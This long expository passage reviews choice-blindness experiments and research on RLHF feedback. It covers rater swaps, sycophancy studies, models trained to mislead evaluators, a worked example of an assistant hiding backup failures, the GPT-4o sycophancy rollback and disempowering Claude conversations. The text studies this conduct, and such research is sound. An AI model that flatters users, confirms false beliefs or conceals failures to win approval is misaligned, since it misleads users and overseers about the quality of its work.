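The experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point at the more attractive one. He laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Each participant saw 15 pairs and explained six choices. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs. He kept a copy of the other woman's photograph behind the chosen one and slid the copy across instead, hiding the chosen one under his sleeve.

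Participants objected immediately to 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions and finally described the trick. Including the swaps that participants then claimed to have noticed, they caught no more than 26%. They were not detectably better at noticing swaps between women who looked very different than between women who looked fairly similar. Participants who could look for as long as they liked noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces they caught at most 27% immediately. Of the participants who noticed no swaps, 84% believed they would have noticed such a trick.

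Participants who missed the swap gave some reasons that could apply only to the woman in the swapped photograph, such as her earrings (Johansson, 2006, *Choice Blindness*). Other reasons could apply only to the original choice. One participant, looking at a solemn woman, said they chose her because she smiled. Many reasons, such as a nice face, could apply to either woman. Independent raters found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. So a customer's fluent, specific reason for liking an agent's work isn't much evidence that she got what she asked for.

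Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, ran the experiment in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle. The experimenters turned the jars over between tastings, so a shopper who took a second spoonful of her favourite jam got the other one. Shoppers objected immediately to about 14% of the swaps. The figure rises to about a third when it includes swaps they reported later and those where they remarked only that the taste or smell had changed. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers noticed fewer than half of the swaps. Those who missed a swap still found the two samples easy to tell apart, and they were about as confident in their choice as shoppers who had received the right jar.

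### Opinions and later preferences

People may notice a swap when it affects something they care about more than jam. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. A slip of paper on the clipboard covered reversed versions of some of them. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, leaving their old ratings beside the new wording. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

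Participants caught 44% of the reversals of general principles and 50% of those about current issues, including the ones they mentioned only afterwards. In all, 69% accepted at least one of two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with the statement, but they still missed about a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. A hurried reader can easily miss the difference between "forbidden" and "permitted", and the experimenter also read the altered view back to participants ("so you do agree that..."). These two facts explain why participants missed reversals more easily than they explain why participants went on to defend the altered view.

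In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers to a survey on issues such as petrol tax shortly before a Swedish election. When asked to explain the altered answers, participants corrected only 22% of them. The experimenters then added up the answers to show which side each voter favoured. Voting intentions moved by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale towards the side that the altered answers supported, compared with 2 points in a control group. About 10% of the voters with altered answers switched sides, and another 19% became undecided. The headline figure of 48% open to switching is less impressive, because a quarter of those people were undecided both before and after.

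The shift in votes did not recur in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tested the face-to-face version on 56 people before a polarised presidential election. Participants missed 60% of the altered answers they were asked about, but nobody who had a candidate switched. Over 3,000 people completed a similar survey online. Participants left 55% of the altered answers uncorrected, and 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

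*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) measured how long the change in preference lasts for faces. In the experiment, 32 people in Singapore chose between faces on a computer, then rated every face about six minutes later. The table shows how much higher participants rated the face they originally chose than the one they rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

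| After choosing, the participant... | Six minutes later | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| explained the face she had chosen | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| explained neither face | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| explained the face she had rejected | 0.38 | 0.55 |

After a swap, people still preferred their original choice on average, but by much less. Two weeks later this effect was gone, at least among the 25 people who returned. Repeated approvals may therefore be misleading. If a decorator paints a room the wrong green and tells the customer it is the one she picked, explaining her choice to a friend may make her like the color more. If she then compliments the room again that afternoon, the mistake would be part of the reason.

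### People who rate AI answers

People who give feedback for RLHF do a similar task, picking the better of two answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and asked each of them to choose between two AI answers 20 times. After half of these choices, Wu showed them one of the answers on a new page, told them it was the one they had picked, and asked them why. For each person, four of these ten answers were ones they had rejected.

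Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none. One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information" about his brightness in the sky.

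That example is less typical than it seems. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped answer, while 34.5% drew on the original and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Many participants may have written from memory without rereading the page. If so, they overlooked the wrong answer rather than accepting it, though a company collecting approvals couldn't tell the difference. Their preferences may also have been weak, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

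Wu's experiment suggests that few participants would have objected if a software fault had reversed their choices. It does not show that those choices were wrong, because Wu swapped the answers after participants had chosen. Wu describes a real fault of this kind in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated AI answers. Correcting the scoring bug changed which answer counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the collection's release.

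Developers can also have language models judge answers in place of people. Wu told fifteen models, none of them among today's strongest, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The models had an advantage over the human raters because their earlier reply was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim. When Wu instead stated a model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

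Wu also trained two reward models on data in which some of the human choices had been reversed. Reversing 16% of the choices halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. For the larger model, it took 33%. The usual check, which measures how often a reward model agrees with human choices on new pairs, was much less sensitive. For the smaller model, reversing 10% of the choices lowered this figure by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Participants let 91% of swaps pass, but this doesn't imply that anything close to 91% of real training data is wrong.

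### Noticing and saying nothing

People who let a swap pass may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, then looked at their supposed choice for five seconds before explaining it. They reported 56% of the swaps at once. After learning about the trick, they picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported and rarely picked out an unswapped pair. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps.

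Many of those who had kept quiet about the swaps said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the mismatches were part of the experiment. One was visibly startled by the first two swaps but then gave reasons for choices they had never made.

Some of this later recognition could be inference. A participant who remembers explaining why they chose a photograph of a lake, but prefers the mountain, can work out that the lake was a swap. But 30 of the 41 mentioned the changes before Grassi and colleagues revealed the trick, and those reports are harder to dismiss as inference.

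The second experiment, with black-and-white faces like those in the original study, gives less support to the idea that people notice and keep quiet. Its 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps at once but later recognised only 20 of the 68 they hadn't reported. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither reported nor recognised. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of awareness, but an earlier pupil study attributed a similar widening to mental effort without awareness, and pupil size can't show which interpretation is right.

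Hall and colleagues considered whether shoppers in the jam study were hiding what they noticed. They argued against this because it isn't awkward to say a second spoonful tastes different, and because many people were astonished when they learned of the trick. Probably some people miss a swap and others notice it but don't say so, in proportions that depend on the task. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven pointed out at least one, and another nine pointed out none but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

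A rater who noticed the wrong answer but kept quiet resembles Susan, the cancer patient who regretted her operation but never told her surgeon. Her approval was misleading, but she could have said what was wrong if somebody had asked. Asking won't help if the rater never noticed the error, so someone judging an agent needs a different remedy in that case.

### Misread goals and what raises detection

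A participant whose chosen face was swapped is in much the same position as a customer whose agent misread her goal, because each has been given something she didn't ask for by someone who treats it as her choice. The difference is that the experimenter knew which face the participant wanted. Because the researchers planted the mismatches, they know how many of them went unnoticed.

| Item swapped | Reported at once | Including later reports |
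|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 9% | not counted by swap |
| Faces on cards, Sweden | 13% | 26% at most |
| Jam and tea | 14% | about 33% |
| Faces on a screen, Singapore | 17% | not counted by swap |
| Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues | 49% | 50% |
| Colour photographs, Germany | 56% | 92% |
| Faces on a screen, Germany | 60% | 72% |

In the Singapore experiment, nobody objected to a face they had really chosen, and 83% of swaps also passed without an objection. Silence was therefore 1 / 0.83, or about 1.2, times as likely after a real choice as after a swap. This likelihood ratio is about the same as in the invented trade where satisfaction raised the probability of understanding only from 80% to 83%. The ratio is at most 1.1 for the AI answers. For the colour photographs it is about 2.3, which would raise the same 80% to 90%. An objection is far more informative than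 silence in such tasks, because people hardly ever object to something they did choose.

People may notice real misreadings more often than these ratios suggest. The two options were often about equally good, so a participant lost little by getting the wrong one, and she had no reason to expect a trick. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. Hall and colleagues concede that anyone would notice if a magician swapped their spouse at the altar. On the other hand, the participants had made their choice moments before and could see or taste the whole result, so their task was easier than that of a homeowner who gives her instructions in March and inspects the work in June.

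Taya and colleagues and Grassi and colleagues both found that people are more likely to notice a swap when they are sure of their choice. People also become more watchful after catching one swap, but seven of the 12 people in Singapore who caught a swap missed a later one. Dissimilar options made swaps easier to notice with jam, tea and the German faces, but not with the original Swedish faces. Familiarity with the options seems to help a great deal. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between well-known chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps.

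Raising the stakes slightly did not help people notice swaps in these studies. Shoppers who knew they would take home the tea they chose caught fewer swaps than other shoppers (20% against 46%), and for jam the gift made no difference. A chance to win a voucher did not help Grassi and colleagues' participants either, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that personal relevance made no difference among young people.

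Asking people whether they noticed a problem can uncover swaps they did not mention during the task. In Singapore, 12 of the 32 participants objected during the task, and another 12 described the swaps when a form asked whether they had noticed any problems. The original Swedish experimenters asked in person whether anything had seemed odd, and that question alone would have uncovered only one more swap. Perhaps people find it easier to complain on paper than to the person who handed them the photograph.

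## AI models trained on human approval

Raters in Wu's experiment let most swaps pass, but their ratings had no effect on the AI's answers. In RLHF, developers use such ratings to change the model. If raters sometimes approve of a bad answer because it looks good, the training pushes the model towards answers that look good. Economists described a version of this problem in human employees long before chatbots existed.

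### Employees who report what the boss thinks

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studied firms that judge an employee's work by a supervisor's opinion. The blog post *Why Yes Men* restates the model simply. A boss asks an employee to estimate some number. The harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own, and nobody will ever learn the true number. She wants to reward good work, but she can only compare his estimate with hers, so she pays him more the closer the two estimates are.

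This works as long as he doesn't know what she thinks. Hard work brings him closer to the truth and so, on average, closer to her opinion. Once he can find out what she thinks, he can earn the bonus by repeating it.

Suppose the head of a bakery chain wants to know how many customers a day a new branch would attract. She guesses 160, and her guesses are typically off by 20. An employee runs a survey, typically off by 10, that gives 100. He then overhears a remark suggesting that she expects 160, and when he infers her guess from such remarks, he is typically off by 10.

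The survey measures the number of customers five times as precisely as the remark does, because the remark reflects her errors as well as his mishearing. An employee who wants the best estimate therefore gives the survey five times as much weight and reports 110. But the remark measures her opinion five times as precisely as the survey does, so an employee who wants the bonus reverses the weights and reports 150.

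The boss is pleased that the survey supports her guess. If she takes the 150 at face value and combines it with her own guess, she plans for about 152 customers. The actual survey result would have led her to plan for 112. Even if she knew exactly how he adjusts his reports, she couldn't undo much of the damage, because she doesn't know precisely how he read her remark. Working backwards from 150 would give her a survey figure that is typically off by about 50, which is less accurate than her own guess.

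Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its employees stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. *Why Yes Men* objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion until the last moment, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that bosses do this because their own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them.

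Users of AI models rarely hide their opinions either. Someone asking for comments on a poem often mentions that she wrote it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) argues that sycophancy can arise even if nobody rewards agreement, because people check an answer less carefully when it confirms what they already believe. If the head of the bakery chain orders a second survey only when the first one surprises her, her employee has a reason to avoid surprising her.

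### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that this behaviour was common. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised the same argument more if the user said he liked it.

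To find out whether human ratings could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset called HH-RLHF, in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer people had chosen, with about 71% accuracy on pairs not used to train it. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

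Training can magnify a small preference. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally good blunt one 56% of the time. The reward model learns to score agreeable answers slightly higher. A model trained only to get the highest score would then give the agreeable answer every time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, so the real effect is smaller.

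*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among a model's high-scoring answers than among its answers overall. For example, if 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic but 40% of its high-scoring answers are, training will make it more sycophantic. If only 20% of its high-scoring answers are, sycophancy should fall.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing for human preferences sometimes reduced sycophancy and sometimes increased it. When they generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often and gave in less to users' wrong suggestions. This is some evidence that training on preferences can make a model more truthful. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model's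 feedback became more biased and it repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so that stage can't have been the only cause.

The researchers also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which the researchers had picked from 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, though for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. People also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. These people couldn't look anything up, and they didn't necessarily hold the misconception themselves. It might be easier to please a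 user who did by agreeing with them.

Agreement is often the right response, though, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, reexamined human preferences with this in mind. It used a language model to judge whether each user's claims were valid and how strongly each answer agreed with them. The table shows how often the answer people preferred agreed with the user more than, as much as, or less than the alternative.

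| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for agreement was modest and often largest where the user was right, but there were worrying exceptions. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal conflict, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How much raters reward unwarranted agreement therefore seems to depend a good deal on who they are and what developers ask them to judge.

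Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because people like flattery. But they point out that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree with users. The model would then have misread the raters' goal, because the raters wanted correct answers and the users in the examples happened to be right. The researchers advise developers to recruit more representative raters and to rebalance the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correcting.

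### Higher approval without better answers

A rise in approval is misleading only if the quality of the model's work doesn't rise with it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and they could run it.

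Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the reading answers, and ten students who knew the programming language well evaluated the programs. All earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

Training raised approval in all three versions of the experiment, but correctness barely changed.

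| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple automatic tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

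In the first version, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The rates in the last column also limit how informative approval can be. Even if evaluators had approved every correct program, they would have been only 3.4 times as likely to approve a correct program as a wrong one before training (1 / 0.296), and 2.1 times as likely afterwards (1 / 0.479). The evaluators had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

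The programming result is less direct evidence about human approval, because Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model and used simple automatic tests instead. Still, the tests matched evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as closely as the evaluators matched each other (0.63). Both models were small even for 2024, and people with more than a few minutes would presumably have caught more errors.

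Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Correctness then improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. So the training method could make the models better at the task, but only with a signal that distinguished correct answers from convincing ones.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

The evaluators could see the whole program, but when an AI agent searches the web or changes files on a computer, its user may see only a short report at the end. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation mathematically. In its model, a person sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and tends to prefer whichever of two attempts she thinks went better. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then trains the AI to maximize how good its work looks to her, rather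 than how good it is.

Suppose an AI assistant copies a photographer's pictures to a backup drive every night, and the copying fails 40% of the time. When the copying fails, the assistant can either show an error message or hide the failure. A successful backup is worth 10 to her. A failure she knows about is worth 0, because she can copy the pictures herself. A hidden failure is worth −10, because she may delete the originals.

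If she sees no error message, she is 90% sure that the backup worked, so she values silence at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

| | Shows failures | Hides failures |
|---|---|---|
| True average value | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Average value as she sees it | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | 8 |
| Average overestimate | 0 | 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 |
| Average underestimate | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |

Training on her feedback favours the assistant that hides failures, even though the one that shows them serves her better. More suspicion would help only if she believed that silence meant failure more than half the time. That would be too pessimistic even if the assistant hid every failure, because the copying fails only 40% of the time.

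Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. It rests on a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If one behaviour looks best but another is actually best, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. By the identity, the first must make the person overestimate the work more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation "deceptive inflation", which is what happens with the hidden backup failures. They call reduced underestimation "overjustification", which means doing too much to make good work visible. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who uses a whole hour with her supervisor to explain last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

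The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. It doesn't establish how often the best-looking behaviour will differ from the best behaviour, or by how much. It applies even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because "deceptive" here describes the effect on the person's beliefs.

In the backup example, the photographer's satisfaction is evidence that the assistant did not learn what she wants. An assistant that did would leave her satisfied on 60% of nights, and one that learned to avoid error messages would leave her satisfied every night, so the likelihood ratio for each satisfied night is 0.6. If she began 80% confident that the assistant had understood her, ten nights in a row without an error message should reduce her confidence to about 2%. She can only work this out if she knows how often to expect backups to fail.

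Developers could also tell the learning algorithm what the person giving feedback can and can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where standard RLHF had picked the wrong action. The adjusted version picked the best action in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. To use the method with real people, a developer would have to know what each person believes about the things they can't see.

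### Ratings given after the consequences

A more direct approach is to let people see the consequences before they rate the AI. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which products have it. If she rates the chatbot immediately, her rating depends on how well she expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by making a product sound better than it is.

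Real consequences take time to appear, so Liang and colleagues simulated them during training. A language model played the customer, chose a product, learned whether it met her needs and then rated the chatbot. The simulated outcome did not depend on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot gained nothing by exaggerating. They also trained a comparison chatbot on ratings the simulated customer gave before learning the outcome. During its training, satisfaction rose steadily while customers' true utility fell below zero.

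The researchers then tried both chatbots on 200 people. They scored true utility as 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature the person needed. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the person paid, so the best purchase scored 1.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
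| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Yet before they learned the outcome, they were as satisfied as the people who used the other chatbot. Satisfaction was detectably correlated with true utility only among users of the other chatbot.

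The experiment is also good evidence that training on preferences can make a model more useful. In the hindsight training, the chatbot still learned only from which of two conversations a simulated customer preferred, but true utility rose throughout. The preferences were better because the customer knew more when she chose.

Hindsight helped here because a buyer can quickly learn whether a television has 8K resolution. Customers who bought nothing got no new information, so one whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable television would have had no reason to lower her rating. The calculus students at the Air Force Academy would have had to wait a year or two to rate their professors with similar hindsight. A developer can simulate the consequences instead of waiting for them, but this helps only if the simulation is roughly right. The participants were also shopping for features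 the researchers had assigned, so they may have checked the chatbot's claims less carefully than people spending their own money would.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. Within days the company withdrew the update for being too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

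OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

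Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' vague doubts and launched the new version.

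OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, the company had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

The problem can't be attributed to the thumbs-up button alone, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That fits the swap experiments, where an objection was much more informative than silence.

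OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people soon regret. It may not help when people never find out that the advice was bad. Many of the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study, for example, were still grateful for their counsellors some thirty years later. The company's other promises address the mistake more directly. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if users liked the model.

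### Measuring sycophancy in newer models

A test for sycophancy has to distinguish it from justified agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 messages to do this, each in the voice of a fictional user who makes a doubtful claim. The messages vary in subject, stakes, how open the user seems to disagreement, and the kind of pressure the user applies, such as flattery or hostility. A language model sorts the replies into seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags only those that fail to challenge a claim that needed correcting. On 299 examples, its judgments matched those of the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

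The researchers used the messages to test 14 models and found that personal information made them more sycophantic. Putting a profile of the user directly before his message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even one with a different fictional user, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Information about a user should help a model understand what he wants, but it evidently also makes the model more likely to tell him what he wants to hear.

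Replacing human raters with language models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model using scoring instructions that either emphasized or played down each value. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with playing them down. Emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

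Developers can also change the reward to discourage sycophancy. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) tried splitting the reward into separate parts, and tested the result on five open models with questions that Sharma and colleagues published. The models became 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to adopt an answer the user suggested, but no more than four points less likely to back down when a user asked whether they were sure.

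## What users of AI assistants and agents rate highly

Raters who compare answers for an AI developer usually judge replies to someone else's question. People who use an AI assistant for their own affairs know better what they wanted, so their approval might be a better sign of whether it understood them. Several recent studies looked at what these users rate highly when they discuss their relationships, get feedback on their writing or have an agent sell their belongings.

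### Thumbs-up ratings in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which means that a conversation could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act against her values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't, or draft a public comment that she sends without noticing that it doesn't express her position.

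The researchers refer to "potential" because they can seldom tell from a transcript what a person values or did next. They had a language model rate each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three dangers. For beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counts as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot as severe. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, concerning beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software.

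With rates this low, classifier errors matter a lot. A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, the announcement of the study, suspected that false alarms alone could exceed the measured rate of severe cases. The researchers found that the model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is only partly reassuring, because on their four-level scale, a rater who called every conversation mild would be within one level for all except the rare severe ones.

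To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings for these conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

| Danger | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
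| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against the user's values | Above average | Well below average |

Users approved of potentially disempowering conversations more often than of others, and this was true in every subject area. Random mistakes by the classifier can't explain this, because they would pull the approval rate of flagged conversations towards the average. A bigger concern is that a classifier meant to detect uncritical acceptance might have flagged conversations partly because the user sounded pleased. Users who handed decisions to Claude often replied with things like "perfect".

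Sharma and colleagues point out two other limits. A rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user who got excellent help with a job application and then a rash verdict on her sister gives one thumbs-up for both. Nobody knows, either, how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The flagged conversations often ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who dislike an assistant's replies tend to leave early, so those who stay may be fairly satisfied whatever the assistant tells them. The researchers conclude only that the ratings don't show what they should if users noticed this kind of behaviour and disliked it.

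### Beliefs people kept and messages they regretted

Some users came to believe, with Claude's encouragement, that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They acted on these beliefs by ending relationships, filing documents or confronting the supposed conspirators. Most kept expressing these beliefs and showed no regret, and their conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

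Other users sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they wished they hadn't. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." Their conversations received ratings well below average.

Both groups may have been equally pleased when they first read Claude's reply. The people who sent messages, like the shopping chatbot's customers, then found out what happened next. When a former partner blocks your number, it is fairly clear that something went wrong. People who believe in secret surveillance get no such feedback, or none they accept, because a technical glitch or an odd coincidence at work only seems to confirm the belief.

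The contrast is partly a product of the method, though. The researchers detected misguided actions largely by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected, and false beliefs partly through statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied people are more likely to make. The figures exclude users who regretted a message but never told Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their rates, 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions, as probable underestimates.

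A man who asks whether his neighbours are spying on him presumably wants to know whether they are. If the assistant assumes he wants it to confirm his suspicion, it has misread his goal, and his thumbs-up is a false positive that could go uncorrected for years. The regretted messages are harder to interpret. Claude may have misjudged what a woman wanted to say to her former partner, or it may have written exactly what she asked for on a bad evening.

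It is sometimes reasonable to approve of an assistant that takes over. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models (another name for reward models) on 360 invented conversations. They generated up to 32 replies to each and kept the one the preference model scored highest, which hardly changed the share of disempowering replies. In one conversation, a tired user with a report due has not eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The higher-scoring reply tells the user to eat, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but asks the user which option sounds more doable. The researchers counted the first reply as disempowering, but the user had asked for a decision, and the second reply arguably misread that request.

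### Four versions of one assistant

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared people's ratings of four randomly assigned versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change, while remaining respectful. The baseline version had no special instructions. The "soft-sycophantic" version was supportive and disagreed only gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version agreed with the user even when that made it less accurate.

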